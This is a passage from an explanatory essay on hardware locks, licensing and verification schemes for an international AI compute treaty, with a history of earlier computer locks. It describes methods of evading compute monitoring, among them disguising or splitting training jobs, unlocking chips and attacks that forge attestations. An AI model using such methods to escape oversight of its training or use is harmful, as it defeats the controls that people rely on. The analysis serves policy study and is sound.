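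The paper's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. A government regulating its own companies can rely largely on billing records and identity checks, because it can fine or prosecute anyone who lies. Rival states can't do that to each other, so they would need evidence that doesn't depend on trust. Of the six mechanisms the paper puts at the core of a treaty, four (operation counters, proof of training, FlexHEG and off switches) still require research. Physical inspection is possible today, and control of the supply chain is partly in force. A first treaty could therefore start with inspectors and factory controls, as MIRI's draft does. The paper's maturity ratings are one author's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than they admit.

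Development would take 18 months to four years, according to an estimate the paper cites, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar range, 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer begins work. They assume that the world's stock of chips keeps growing fast enough to make the old ones irrelevant. That assumption conflicts with proposals to limit chip production, because the fewer new chips factories make, the longer the unlocked ones matter.

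Adding locks to existing machines would be quicker. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which carries data between a server and the rest of the data centre and so can monitor most large jobs. An add-on part is easier to remove than one inside the chip, so it would also need a sealed enclosure.

### Recognising forbidden work

Unless the authority is willing to stop everything, as Buterin's scheme would, someone has to decide which work to license. This is the hardest part of the idea, because forbidden and permitted work use the same arithmetic.

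Training a neural network mostly means multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each takes about two billion operations, whatever the numbers stand for. A video game multiplies the coordinates of each object by a matrix to show it from a new angle. A weather model repeatedly updates the temperature, pressure and wind at millions of points from the values at neighbouring points, and programmers can write much of this as matrix arithmetic. The best programs for predicting a protein's shape are themselves neural networks, so a chip that blocked all training would also block the training of those programs.

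A whole cluster gives better clues to the kind of work being done than a single chip does. Weather models usually calculate to more decimal places than AI does. In a large AI training run, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate and exchange results, a cycle that shows up in network traffic and power use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifiers using signals like these have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model.

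A classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time would still raise mostly false alarms if training runs were rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 jobs are training runs, and the classifier gets 5 per cent of each kind of job wrong. It would catch 95 training runs but also flag 4,995 innocent jobs, so inspectors would find about 53 false alarms for every real one. The 95 per cent figure also comes from users who weren't trying to hide anything. No one has systematically tested these classifiers against people who disguise their work, for instance by adding pointless calculations or exchanging results less often.

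A developer could also disguise forbidden work by splitting it into smaller jobs. RAND researchers calculated that the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could in theory have been hidden as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Receipts from a FlexHEG could link the jobs if they all ran on chips with the lock.

Petrie and colleagues accept that their device can only separate uses that differ technically. A program that searches software for security flaws, for example, does the same work whether an engineer wants to repair them or a thief wants to exploit them. Rules on the size of a training run rely on a technical difference, but a rule against "dangerous" AI doesn't, unless someone first works out which measurable features make a system dangerous.

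In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to avoid this guessing. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training and store its hash. Later, inspectors would pick some chips at random and ask the owner for the full snapshots, the code and the data. They would rerun a short stretch of the training to check that it led from one snapshot to the next. An owner who lied about the training would need a false account that still reproduced the real snapshots.

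Checking a random sample of chips would keep the work manageable. If a secret project used 1,000 of 100,000 chips, checking 300 at random would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. To protect trade secrets, the checks would run on a neutral group of computers that both sides trusted. Shavit left the design of an efficient and provably secure method to future work.

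David Schneider-Joseph, an expert on AI workloads who had a leading role in advising the US government on its chip export controls, shared this hope and spent months looking for such a mechanism. He concluded that there probably wasn't one. He knows of no technical way to stop only the excessively risky uses while leaving nearly everyone else their privacy and freedom, and of no real precedent for it in the history of computing. He also rejects the comparison with uranium, because a government can control uranium without watching the people who use the electricity it generates. AI chips are themselves the general-purpose technology, so controlling what they do means watching their users.

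His report of an unsuccessful search is evidence, because he was well placed to succeed, but it is not a proof. Rice's theorem, a related result proved in the 1950s, shows that no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program has a given kind of behaviour. A regulator could avoid this limit by accepting only programs written in a restricted form, but the locked computer would then no longer be general-purpose.

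### Making the data centre fit only permitted work

Current research on verification mostly aims to set up data centres so that they can run finished models but can't train new ones at any useful speed. This is much easier than recognising training among all possible programs. Plan A proposes several measures of this kind.

The first is to remove the fast network between racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, and limit how much data each rack can exchange with the outside. A chatbot's answers are tiny, but training requires racks to exchange updates to the whole model. For a model with a trillion parameters, one update is about a trillion bytes, which would take more than a day to send at 10 megabytes a second. Developers could partly get around this with a recent method that compresses updates about 146-fold and sends them only once every 30 steps. On rough assumptions, training would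 then be about ten times slower than normal. It would have to be a thousand times slower before hidden training elsewhere became the greater worry. Video-generating models are a further problem, because they need much more bandwidth for legitimate work.

Inspectors could also have each rack's memory wiped periodically to keep a partly trained model from building up there. This is far from practical. In an early test, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched, although moving the storage drives out of the rack should make wiping much faster.

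Replay is more promising. A recorder copies everything that enters and leaves the racks. Inspectors then choose a few answers at random, rerun the declared model on the same questions and check whether the answers match. With a small replay computer, they could expect to catch an operator after around a thousand dishonest calculations. But if the inspectors own that computer, they could learn the company's methods and read its customers' conversations, and if the company owns it, the inspectors can't see which program it runs.

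One proposal is to check only the size of each task. Reproducing an answer from a fixed model takes little input, about two megabytes for a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Reproducing a single step in training a large model also requires the current state of the training, which may be 10 to 20 terabytes, or several million times as much. An inspector could therefore set a low limit on the data and calculation behind each answer without looking at the content. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its contents, might allow the same check with less trust. In one small experiment, producing such a proof took over a million times as long as the calculation itself. That may be tolerable if inspectors ask for a proof of only one token in a billion, but specialists disagree about how much the overhead would grow with long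 conversations.

These ideas are the best reply to Schneider-Joseph so far, but they answer only part of his objection. They could work in a data centre whose owner has agreed to run a few known models all day. A university computer that runs a weather model in the morning and a new physics program in the afternoon doesn't fit that pattern, and neither does a laptop. Petrie and Aarne list four general ways of checking work: auditing detailed logs, scanning programs automatically, having developers declare each calculation in advance, and allowing access only through an approved set of commands. All except scanning require the user to explain or restrict the work beforehand, which a company with a billion-dollar data centre can hire people to do.

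### Five billion licences a week

Issuing licences would also be much more work if governments extended the lock to every phone, laptop and home graphics card. If there were 5 billion such devices and each needed its own weekly licence, the authority would have to issue an average of about 8,300 licences a second. Computers could manage this, although demand would be much higher when people switched their devices on in the morning. A long breakdown in the licensing system would shut off devices around the world.

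Mistakes would be harder to manage. If the system wrongly refused only 0.01 per cent of renewals, 500,000 devices would stop working every week, or 26 million a year. The cause might be a faulty clock, a damaged file or a week without an internet connection. Each owner would need a way to prove that the refusal was a mistake, possibly without a working phone or computer.

Buterin's shared signature would remove much of the load, because the authority would sign once a week and every device could download the same short file. It wouldn't help people who are offline or whose device fails to read the file. Buterin wants the lock only on industrial hardware. He sees the nuisance of going online every week as an advantage, because it would make people resist extending the scheme to consumer devices.

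A data centre with 100,000 AI chips would need one licence about every six seconds, and the same error rate would stop ten chips a week. That could interrupt a large training run, but operators already plan for broken chips. Technicians in the building could call the licensing office, show an inspector the stopped chips and have them running again the same day.

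## Could ordinary computers be left alone?

Ordinary computers could probably be left alone for the next few years, because phones and laptops are a very poor substitute for AI chips. How long that will last is much less certain and depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve.

### Why phones and laptops hardly count today

If Anyone Builds It's *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?* proposes that governments act soon, by shutting some enormous data centres and stopping production of the most advanced AI chips. It says most people "wouldn't even notice the difference". It acknowledges that this was already harder in 2025 than it would have been in 2020 or 2023, and that companies were trying to open more factories.

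In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the price of an H100 at about $40,000 and reasons that anyone whose computer cost less can be fairly sure it doesn't contain one. Plan A's reporting rules start far above a single H100. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), they would first apply to companies that had bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, and within a year to every company holding more than about 2,800, worth roughly $18 million.

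Linking many weak machines together is possible but very inefficient. Training a trillion-parameter model requires about 16 terabytes of working data, which would fill about 200 H100s (80 gigabytes each), 500 of the best gaming cards of 2025 (32 gigabytes each) or 2,000 phones (8 gigabytes each). The machines must also keep combining their results. A home connection that uploads 10 megabytes a second is 90,000 times slower than the fast links between H100s, so most of the machines would spend most of their time waiting.

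Plan A, according to Alexander, calculates that training one frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. Alexander thinks the Chinese government might just be able to enlist that many, but not secretly. He also reports that the largest successful "decentralised" training run, with chips in different places, has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips.

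He doesn't give the size of the model or the speed of the devices behind the first figure, but rough arithmetic makes it believable. Suppose the run takes 10^27 operations and the world has 5 billion devices, so that 5 to 10 per cent is 250 to 500 million. For the run to finish in 100 days, each device would have to contribute 230 to 460 billion useful operations a second. A good recent phone can manage about two trillion at best, so it would have to work at 12 to 23 per cent of its top speed. That is optimistic over home and mobile connections, so Plan A may underestimate how many devices a developer would need.

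The second figure is also about right. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so the 10-billion-parameter models that start-ups have trained across several continents would take about 6 × 10^22 operations for a trillion tokens, or 0.06 per cent of a 10^26 run. But the record reflects what a few small companies have paid for so far, not a physical limit.

These numbers suggest that inspectors can ignore phones and laptops for now and concentrate on data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking how data centres develop and run AI appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. According to the same paper, however, detailed rules for AI in mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons would face severe political obstacles.

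### Where gaming cards fit

Gaming cards are harder to exempt. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the American think tank IAPS, estimates that data-centre chips would train large models about three times faster than high-end consumer graphics cards in 2025, and about five times faster by 2035. The consumer cards cost less than a tenth as much. On the 2025 figures, 24 gaming cards could do the work of eight data-centre chips for less than the price of three.

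Data centre operators still prefer the expensive chips, partly because gaming cards fit awkwardly in server racks and Nvidia's driver licence forbids their use in data centres. According to the study, such problems are manageable with enough engineering. Chinese workshops were reportedly already refitting gaming cards with more memory for AI work.

IAPS also simulated a determined Chinese effort to stockpile gaming cards. China could collect hundreds of thousands, or even millions, over ten years, though better enforcement might reduce that to about a third. The stockpile would be enough to quickly replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but its computing power would probably be at most about a fifth of what China could get from its own AI chips. Gaming cards are therefore a side issue for export controls, but they matter more for a worldwide halt, because GPT-4 took roughly twenty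 times as much computation as MIRI's draft treaty would allow anyone to use.

One of the treaty's drafters, replying to a critic online, accepted that the gap between AI chips and consumer hardware is small. The drafter guessed that an H100 is 3 to 300 times better at AI work than most consumer laptops, but probably less than ten times better than the top consumer graphics cards. Some desktop cards that Nvidia sells for AI come within a factor of three of its data-centre chips, and the drafter expected the treaty to count those as AI chips. The drafter thought banning the best consumer cards would be "not so bad", but banning laptops would be very costly or impossible.

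Almost no one who owns such a card would fall under the treaty's monitoring rule. The rule applies above 16 H100-equivalents, and each card counts as a third of an H100, so a home would need almost 50 cards to reach the threshold.

The boundary is hard to write into law. Under American export rules, a chip's treatment depends on whether it was "designed or marketed for use in data centers", which is a test of the maker's intentions more than of what the chip can do. IAPS would like a technical definition eventually but recommends keeping this one for now, because chip designers could get around every technical definition it knows of. Nvidia got around the first American rules in 2022. They applied to chips with links of 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Nvidia sold China a version of its A100 chip with links of 400. The government rewrote the rules a year later.

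Some of Alexander's readers fear that chipmakers would keep designing products just below the limit, AI developers would buy them, and regulators would lower the limit each time, until the rules covered everything that computes. Others reply that laws often draw arbitrary lines and that a regulator can leave a safety margin.

Chipmakers' own interests have so far helped keep gaming cards less useful for AI. They want businesses to buy their more expensive chips, and IAPS notes that Nvidia has deliberately limited some gaming cards. IAPS also warns that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only product Nvidia could sell to Chinese AI developers. A strict worldwide limit on AI chips would tempt chipmakers to make gaming cards better at AI for customers everywhere.

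### What eight chips can do in a year

Yudkowsky and Soares's suggested limit of eight H100s makes a convenient test. Training typically achieves perhaps 40 per cent of a chip's full speed, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds, so in a year the eight chips perform:

8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^23 operations

MIRI's draft treaty would require review of training runs above 10^22 operations and ban those above 10^24, so a run of 10^23 would be reviewed but not automatically banned. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes 10^23 as well below the frontier. The first model in its records above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Eight H100s would need a thousand years to perform 10^26 operations.

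But the computation needed to match Grok-3 falls every year as methods improve. If it falls threefold a year, a hundredfold drop takes about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3), though this depends heavily on the rate.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to halve | Time to fall a hundredfold | Time to fall a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
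| 60-fold | 2 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Someone with eight H100s could start a year-long training run to match Grok-3 after about six years of progress at the slowest of these rates, or after less than two years at the fastest.

Estimates from Epoch AI and MIRI, the latest from December 2025, span this range. An older forecast by CNAS, a Washington think tank, fits the slow end. CNAS expected better methods and cheaper hardware together to cut the cost of training a model to any given level of capability by a factor of about four each year, or about a thousand over five years.

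Part of the disagreement is over how to count distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model can reach a given score with a fraction of the usual computation, and the estimate depends heavily on whether this is treated as a better method or as reusing the larger model's work. Companies also rarely publish how much computation they used, and a model trained to do well on tests can seem more capable than it is.

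The very fast rates may therefore be a poor guide to a world with a ceiling on training. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, and under a ceiling nobody would be building stronger models. It could help people catch up with existing models, but probably couldn't take them far beyond those.

Nobody knows how much computation the first really dangerous system would need, either. Suppose it were 10^28 operations with today's methods, a hundred times the Grok-3 threshold. The requirement would have to fall 100,000-fold before eight H100s could train the system in a year. That would take about ten and a half years if the requirement fell threefold a year, and just under three if it fell sixtyfold. At the slower rate, a single gaming card a third as fast as an H100 could do the same about three years after the eight H100s, and a laptop a hundred times slower than an H100 about six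 years after the eight H100s. These dates ignore memory limits, which would push them back, and hardware improvements, which would bring them forward. Still, small clusters would become a problem several years before gaming computers, and gaming computers before laptops, so governments would have some warning.

Plan A's estimate of 5 to 10 per cent of all devices would shrink in the same way. If methods improved a hundredfold, a model as good as today's best would need 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of them, or 2.5 to 5 million devices. Alexander's argument that nobody could do this secretly would then be much weaker.

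### Would better methods reach small computers?

One good reply from defenders of data-centre controls is that past improvements may not carry over to small machines. Many methods save a lot of computation in very large training runs but little in small ones, and one defender of Plan A estimates that about 90 per cent of progress depends on scale. If so, dividing today's computing requirement by three every year exaggerates what a home computer will be able to do.

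They also point out that large data centres would stay ahead. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the computation used to train leading models has roughly doubled every six months for the past decade. At the threefold rate, the computation needed for any given capability falls more slowly than that. Far stronger models in data centres could therefore help defend against a model that someone trained at home. This argument fits Plan A, which lets the best models keep improving for years, better than it fits MIRI's treaty, which would stop them from improving while home computers caught up.

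Neither reply deals with a completely new approach to AI. Some researchers expect a breakthrough to come from people experimenting with small models, and think tens of thousands of groups could then build a superintelligence from scratch. Their main reason for thinking modest hardware might be enough is the human brain. By one common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, about as many as a single H100. Twenty years of learning at that rate comes to 6 × 10^23 operations, which is below the treaty's upper limit.

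The comparison with the brain is shaky because estimates of the brain's computing power differ enormously, evolution gives children much of their ability before birth, and nobody knows how to write a program that learns as efficiently as a child. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that advanced AI must always need a data centre.

Limits on training also do not affect models that people already have at home. In July 2026, Alexander expected open-weight models to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Those two models had raised fears about hacking. Nobody can add reliable safeguards to a model that runs on its owner's computer. Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models would not require inspectors to search anyone's laptop. Alexander still considers the ban a real loss of freedom, though perhaps a small one. Recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million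 to train, and companies may not want to give away models that cost $10 billion.

### Plan A's rules for consumer chips

If production of consumer hardware heads for twice today's level, Plan A's fallback is to cap it, have makers redesign the chips so they can't train AI, or both. Alexander says that at current growth rates production would not double until the mid-2030s. It could double much sooner if advanced AI caused an economic boom.

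A government would cap the amount of consumer hardware that companies may produce each year and issue tradable permits for that amount. A company that wanted to make more would buy permits from one that wanted to make less, and would pass the cost on to its customers. Redesigned chips would need no permit, which would give every company a reason to switch to them. Alexander compares this to a tax and stresses that nobody would need a licence to own a laptop.

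This trigger measures hardware but not improvements in algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, less than eight months of progress has the same effect as doubling the number of devices. Consumer production might take most of a decade to double, and algorithms could improve several thousandfold in that time. A rule based on production can therefore work only if something else holds algorithms back.

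Plan A tries to slow improvements in algorithms. Its governments would steer companies towards larger training runs and away from new algorithms because, as Hamamoto explains, a giant data centre can be switched off but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm. The duty to publish research would also help, because companies would gain less from discoveries. But it would make every improvement available to anyone with a small computer.

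Redesigning the chips is hard because graphics and AI rely on the same matrix arithmetic. Running a model (inference) and training one are also similar. To run a model, a chip multiplies data by the model's parameters. To train it, the chip does this and then works backwards through the same parameters, using more multiplications to find out how to adjust each one. A programmable chip that can run a model can therefore also train one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has listed "inference-only" hardware and tracking consumer compute sales among the possible measures for governments. The surest version of such hardware would have one model's parameters built permanently into its circuits, but its owner could never update the model.

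The best reply is that a redesigned chip only needs to be bad at training AI. Designers could give it less memory, slower links to other chips, or weaker circuits for the low-precision matrix arithmetic that AI uses most. Graphics performance would fall less because graphics use a broader mix of calculations, but it would still fall somewhat, since many games now use small neural networks to sharpen images.

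If the redesign made training ten times slower, a frontier model would need 50–100 per cent of the world's devices instead of 5–10 per cent. Algorithmic progress would cancel that gain in about two years if it ran at threefold a year, or seven months at sixtyfold. Devices sold before the redesign would not be slowed at all.

How designers limited the chips would matter a good deal for freedom. A chip with less memory is less capable, but it still runs whatever its owner chooses. Firmware that detected and stopped AI training would be DRM on a home computer. Some of Alexander's readers said they feared this more than the cap. One wanted a guarantee that no rule would ever apply to a machine that runs from an ordinary household socket.

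### The progress that builds up during a pause

Controls can also make the eventual return to AI development more sudden. If people can't build larger models for some years but keep improving chips and algorithms, unused potential accumulates, which researchers call an overhang. When the controls end or collapse, companies can use all of it at once. Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 account of a debate on pausing AI, explains that many people find this worrying because a sudden jump removes the chance that gradual progress gives researchers to find and fix problems in fairly simple systems before building stronger ones.

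The jump after a five-year pause could be large. Alexander says the price of a given amount of computing power falls about 30 per cent a year, so after five years the same money would buy six times as much. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, each operation would also achieve 243 times as much, and a company could do about 1,400 times as much with the same budget. If the pause slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, the company could do about 45 times as much.

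These figures assume that factories keep making better and cheaper chips. A cap on production would shrink the hardware part, and if governments dismantled the most advanced factories, it could disappear for years. MIRI's ban on research would reduce the rest. A short, simple pause on large training runs would reduce neither part, which is one reason Alexander found nobody in the 2023 debate willing to defend such a pause.

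Plan A deliberately accepts a large hardware overhang. In its scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, and governments prevent companies from using them to build a superintelligence. One critic calls this "dry tinder" because, if the deal failed, someone could quickly turn all those chips to building one. Plan A addresses this risk by putting many of the data centres where the rival power could destroy or seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. That might remove much of the hardware in a crisis, but the published algorithms would remain.

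If governments left ordinary computers alone, phones, laptops and gaming cards would keep improving throughout a pause, as would the methods for using them, and this would add to the overhang. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause, argued that it would get harder to enforce every year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller. Another participant thought an indefinite pause would either collapse and release the overhang or need increasingly harsh international pressure to continue.

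Alexander also tried an online forecasting tool that predicted extremely powerful AI by 2040. Even when he changed its settings to severely restrict everyone's computing power, he couldn't delay the date beyond 2070. Once a laptop was enough for such AI, he wrote, governments would have to ban all computing, keep tightening the limits on it, or accept that AI was coming. He doubted that voters would tolerate the first two. Many people dislike AI enough to support a ban, but he expected them to change their minds once the ban interfered with their laptops and gaming computers.

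## How well have earlier locks on computers held?

Earlier locks on computers have held badly on the whole, though a few have lasted ten years or more. Skilled owners defeated most commercial locks within a few years. Most government schemes collapsed earlier, because companies, voters or foreign governments objected. North Korea has kept its locks in place, with the help of police who inspect people's phones.

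### DVDs and games consoles

In 1996 film studios began selling DVDs encrypted with the Content Scramble System. An industry body gave the keys only to manufacturers that accepted its rules, so nobody could lawfully write a free player for the Linux operating system. In October 1999 a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, Jon Lech Johansen, and two anonymous programmers released a program that removed the encryption.

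The lock had held for about three years. A New York court barred a magazine from publishing the program and a Norwegian court acquitted Johansen twice, but by then the program was all over the internet. The studios couldn't change the lock without making every existing player useless. They still sold DVDs very profitably, because most customers never tried to copy one. A lock that stops only ordinary customers would not be enough for a treaty that aims to stop a few determined developers.

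Games consoles have done better. The locks on Sony's PlayStation 3, released in 2006, held for about four years. At first Sony let owners install Linux on the console. It withdrew the option in April 2010, citing security, and that December a group of hackers showed that they had defeated the console's main protections. The group argued that hobbyists had left the console alone for so long because they could already run their own programs on it.

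Microsoft designed the Xbox One (2013) on the assumption that its owner would physically tamper with it. No public method of playing copied games on it appeared for more than ten years. Microsoft also let owners run home-made programs for a small fee, which removed many hobbyists' reason to attack the lock. The Xbox One is the best evidence that a well-designed lock can hold against someone who owns the device, although no government is known to have tried to break it.

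### Nvidia's mining limiter

The closest precedent for a graphics card that refuses one kind of calculation is a limiter that Nvidia introduced in 2021. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards to mine Ethereum, whose network paid people for repeating a particular calculation. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the new RTX 3060 card's driver (control software) would recognise this calculation and halve its speed. Miners could buy separate cards without display outputs. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, Nvidia promised that a secure handshake between driver, chip and firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

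Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining with the RTX 3060 lasted less than three weeks. The card went on sale on 25 February 2021, and by mid-March Nvidia had released a test driver without the limit. The company told TechRadar, in *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*, that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". It withdrew the driver, but miners already had copies. In a comment under AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (2021), Ryan Smith called the release a mistake that Nvidia could never undo, because every earlier driver for the card had contained the limit.

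Nvidia announced a stronger version of the lock for more cards in May 2021. Mining programs gradually brought the locked cards up to as much as 70 per cent of their normal speed. About a year after the announcement, the company NiceHash offered full speed on most of them, as Mann (2022) reported in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*. It soon reached 90 per cent on the rest, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

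Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. A month later, Nvidia removed the mining limiter from its RTX 30-series cards without mentioning it in the release notes, as TechPowerUp reported in *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) describes a test in which one card's mining speed rose from 75 million to 103 million attempts a second with the new driver.

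The limiter was easier to design than an AI lock would be. It had to recognise one fixed, published algorithm, and it didn't restrict mining of many other cryptocurrencies. AI developers can change their training methods at any time. Halving their speed would also achieve little, because better methods could make up the loss within months.

However, Nvidia's card never needed fresh permission to run, so anyone with the faulty driver could keep using it. Chips that reject old firmware and have expiring licences would recover from a mistake like this at the next renewal. Recovery would be harder if the licensing authority leaked its private key.

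### Locks that governments ordered

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. The chip would have put a government-controlled function inside private equipment, though it did not restrict what a computer could run and nobody had to buy it.

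In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while evading the government's access. Foreign customers did not want phones for which the US government held the keys, and free encryption software was already available. The government itself was the main buyer, and by 1996 it had effectively given up.

A US Senate bill of March 2002 would have come much closer to universal control. Senator Ernest Hollings, with support from Disney and other media companies, proposed banning the sale of any "digital media device" without approved copy protection. His definition covered almost anything that could copy a digital work, including ordinary computers and much of their software. Manufacturers and media companies would have had a year to agree on a standard before the government imposed one. Computer companies opposed the bill, and the Senate never voted on it.

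China went further in May 2009, when its industry ministry ordered that every new personal computer sold from 1 July come with a filter called Green Dam. The ministry said the filter would protect children from pornography, and paid about 40 million yuan (roughly $6 million) for a year's use. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that it also blocked political phrases, and that its security flaws could let any website a user visited take over the computer. An American company accused the developers of copying its code.

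Chinese internet users, computer makers and the US government all protested. On 30 June, a day before the deadline, the ministry postponed the order, and in August it said that home users would not have to install the filter. It kept the filter for schools and internet cafés. Green Dam is a warning for anyone planning to lock every device. Even a state with strong control over its companies backed down, and the filter was so badly written that it exposed its users to criminals.

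### North Korea's signed files

North Korea comes closest to universal controls. In 2016 three German security researchers described a North Korean tablet, the Woolim, that opened only files signed by the government or created by the owner on the same tablet. An unsigned song or document from a friend's device would not open. The tablet also took screenshots during use, which users could view but not delete. North Korean phones have similar restrictions.

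North Korea's locks have been in use for more than ten years and seem to work on most people, although nobody outside the country can measure this properly. *Project Reveal*, a 2022 study, interviewed two escapees with unusual technical training who said they had defeated the locks on their phones. Since 2020, the government has had a law that punishes people for installing software to get round the controls. Many North Koreans avoid the locks by watching foreign films on smuggled players.

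Besides using cryptography, the government controls which devices shops may sell, keeps almost everyone off the global internet, sends police to inspect phones, and punishes people severely for foreign media. Citizens can't install foreign software or freely exchange files. The financial cost of these controls can't be separated from the country's other troubles. A democracy that copied only the cryptographic signatures would probably get much weaker results.

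### The recent record of data-centre chips

An AI licence lock would build on existing protections, the most important of which is the trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor sealed off from the rest of the machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE lets customers use a rented computer without the cloud company seeing their work. The TEE also signs the machine's attestations.

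In October 2025 researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest server processors. With the stolen keys, the researchers could pass Nvidia's checks while running AI work without any protection. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the attack required physical access to the machine and equipment costing less than $1,000. It took three minutes, by Schneier's account, but the attacker also had to control the operating system. A data-centre operator has both physical access to the machines and control of their operating systems.

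In response to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that it does not design these products to withstand physical attacks of this type, and AMD took the same view. Schneier replied that such protections are supposed to guard against physical access. A customer who rents chips from a reputable company may accept this limit, because the rental company has little reason to attack its own machines. A treaty inspector could not accept it, because the owner of the machines is the party most likely to cheat.

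The flaw is hard to repair in chips already sold. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that a proper fix requires changes to the hardware and that waiting for one is not realistic. An older Intel design for consumer computers resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it reduced performance. The design protected at most 256 megabytes of memory, and servers often need to protect terabytes.

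Other protections have failed without anyone touching the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The chip uses this secret to derive the key that proves its identity. *πCreds* (2026) reports that researchers have also forged attestations on AMD's system. An inspector would have no way to tell these forgeries from real attestations.

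Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can protect work on up to eight chips at once, and Nvidia says that software never has access to the signing key inside them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that outsiders find such claims hard to check because the system is proprietary and very complex. According to Petrie and colleagues, there is also no applicable standard for protecting AI chips against tampering.

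These failures rule out today's products as the sole basis for a treaty between rivals, but they don't prove that a better lock is impossible. None of the products had the sealed enclosure that FlexHEG's designers want, and manufacturers chose speed over resistance to physical attack because their customers pay for speed.

### One film or ten thousand chips

The copy protection on a film fails everywhere once one person makes an unlocked copy, because everyone else can copy that. A chip can't be copied, so an attacker may have to defeat the lock again on every chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) therefore aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, and can tolerate a few being unlocked.

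How much this helps depends on the work needed for each chip. If unlocking one took a laboratory a month, unlocking 10,000 would take a hundred laboratories more than eight years, by which time the chips would be obsolete. But if an attack took three minutes per server, and each server held eight chips, one technician could unlock all 1,250 servers in about 63 hours. A flaw that software could exploit would be worse, since an attacker might use it on thousands of machines at once, and the chip lock would then fail much as the DVD lock did.

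A forbidden AI project's need for secrecy should also favour the lock. People who broke the locks on DVDs or consoles usually published their methods, and within months anyone could download a program that did the same. A forbidden project would have to unlock thousands of chips, power them and employ people to run them without being reported by an informer or found by an inspector. But secrecy also hurts the defenders, because they can't repair a flaw they don't know about. NiceHash kept its method for unlocking Nvidia's cards secret, presumably to prevent a fix, and a government that found a way to unlock chips would have better reasons to keep it secret.

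The attackers would be far stronger than hobbyists. The main opponent in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is a covert project with about $1 billion, a million times the cost of the TEE.fail equipment. The paper's harder case is a state that attacks the lock openly, since it has no need for secrecy if it has already decided to leave the treaty. Such a state may have helped design or manufacture the chips, and may know unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

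For this reason, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than hardware that nobody can break. Film studios and console makers had no inspectors in people's homes, but inspectors in a declared data centre could examine the enclosures and keep cameras on the servers, so an attacker would have to open a machine without being seen. Locks on smuggled chips in a hidden building would not have these protections.

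A lock on home computers would lose most of these advantages. Governments couldn't inspect billions of devices, and one hobbyist could release a program that unlocked a whole model range. Many owners would have a reason to use it, because they would want to run harmless but unapproved programs, as PlayStation owners did.

Vipra argues in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that chipmaking is too expensive, concentrated and secretive for dissident programmers to create an open alternative to locked AI chips, as they did with free software. But Vipra expects that unilateral US locks would encourage other governments to build chip industries that don't depend on American technology.

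### Does every lock become spyware?

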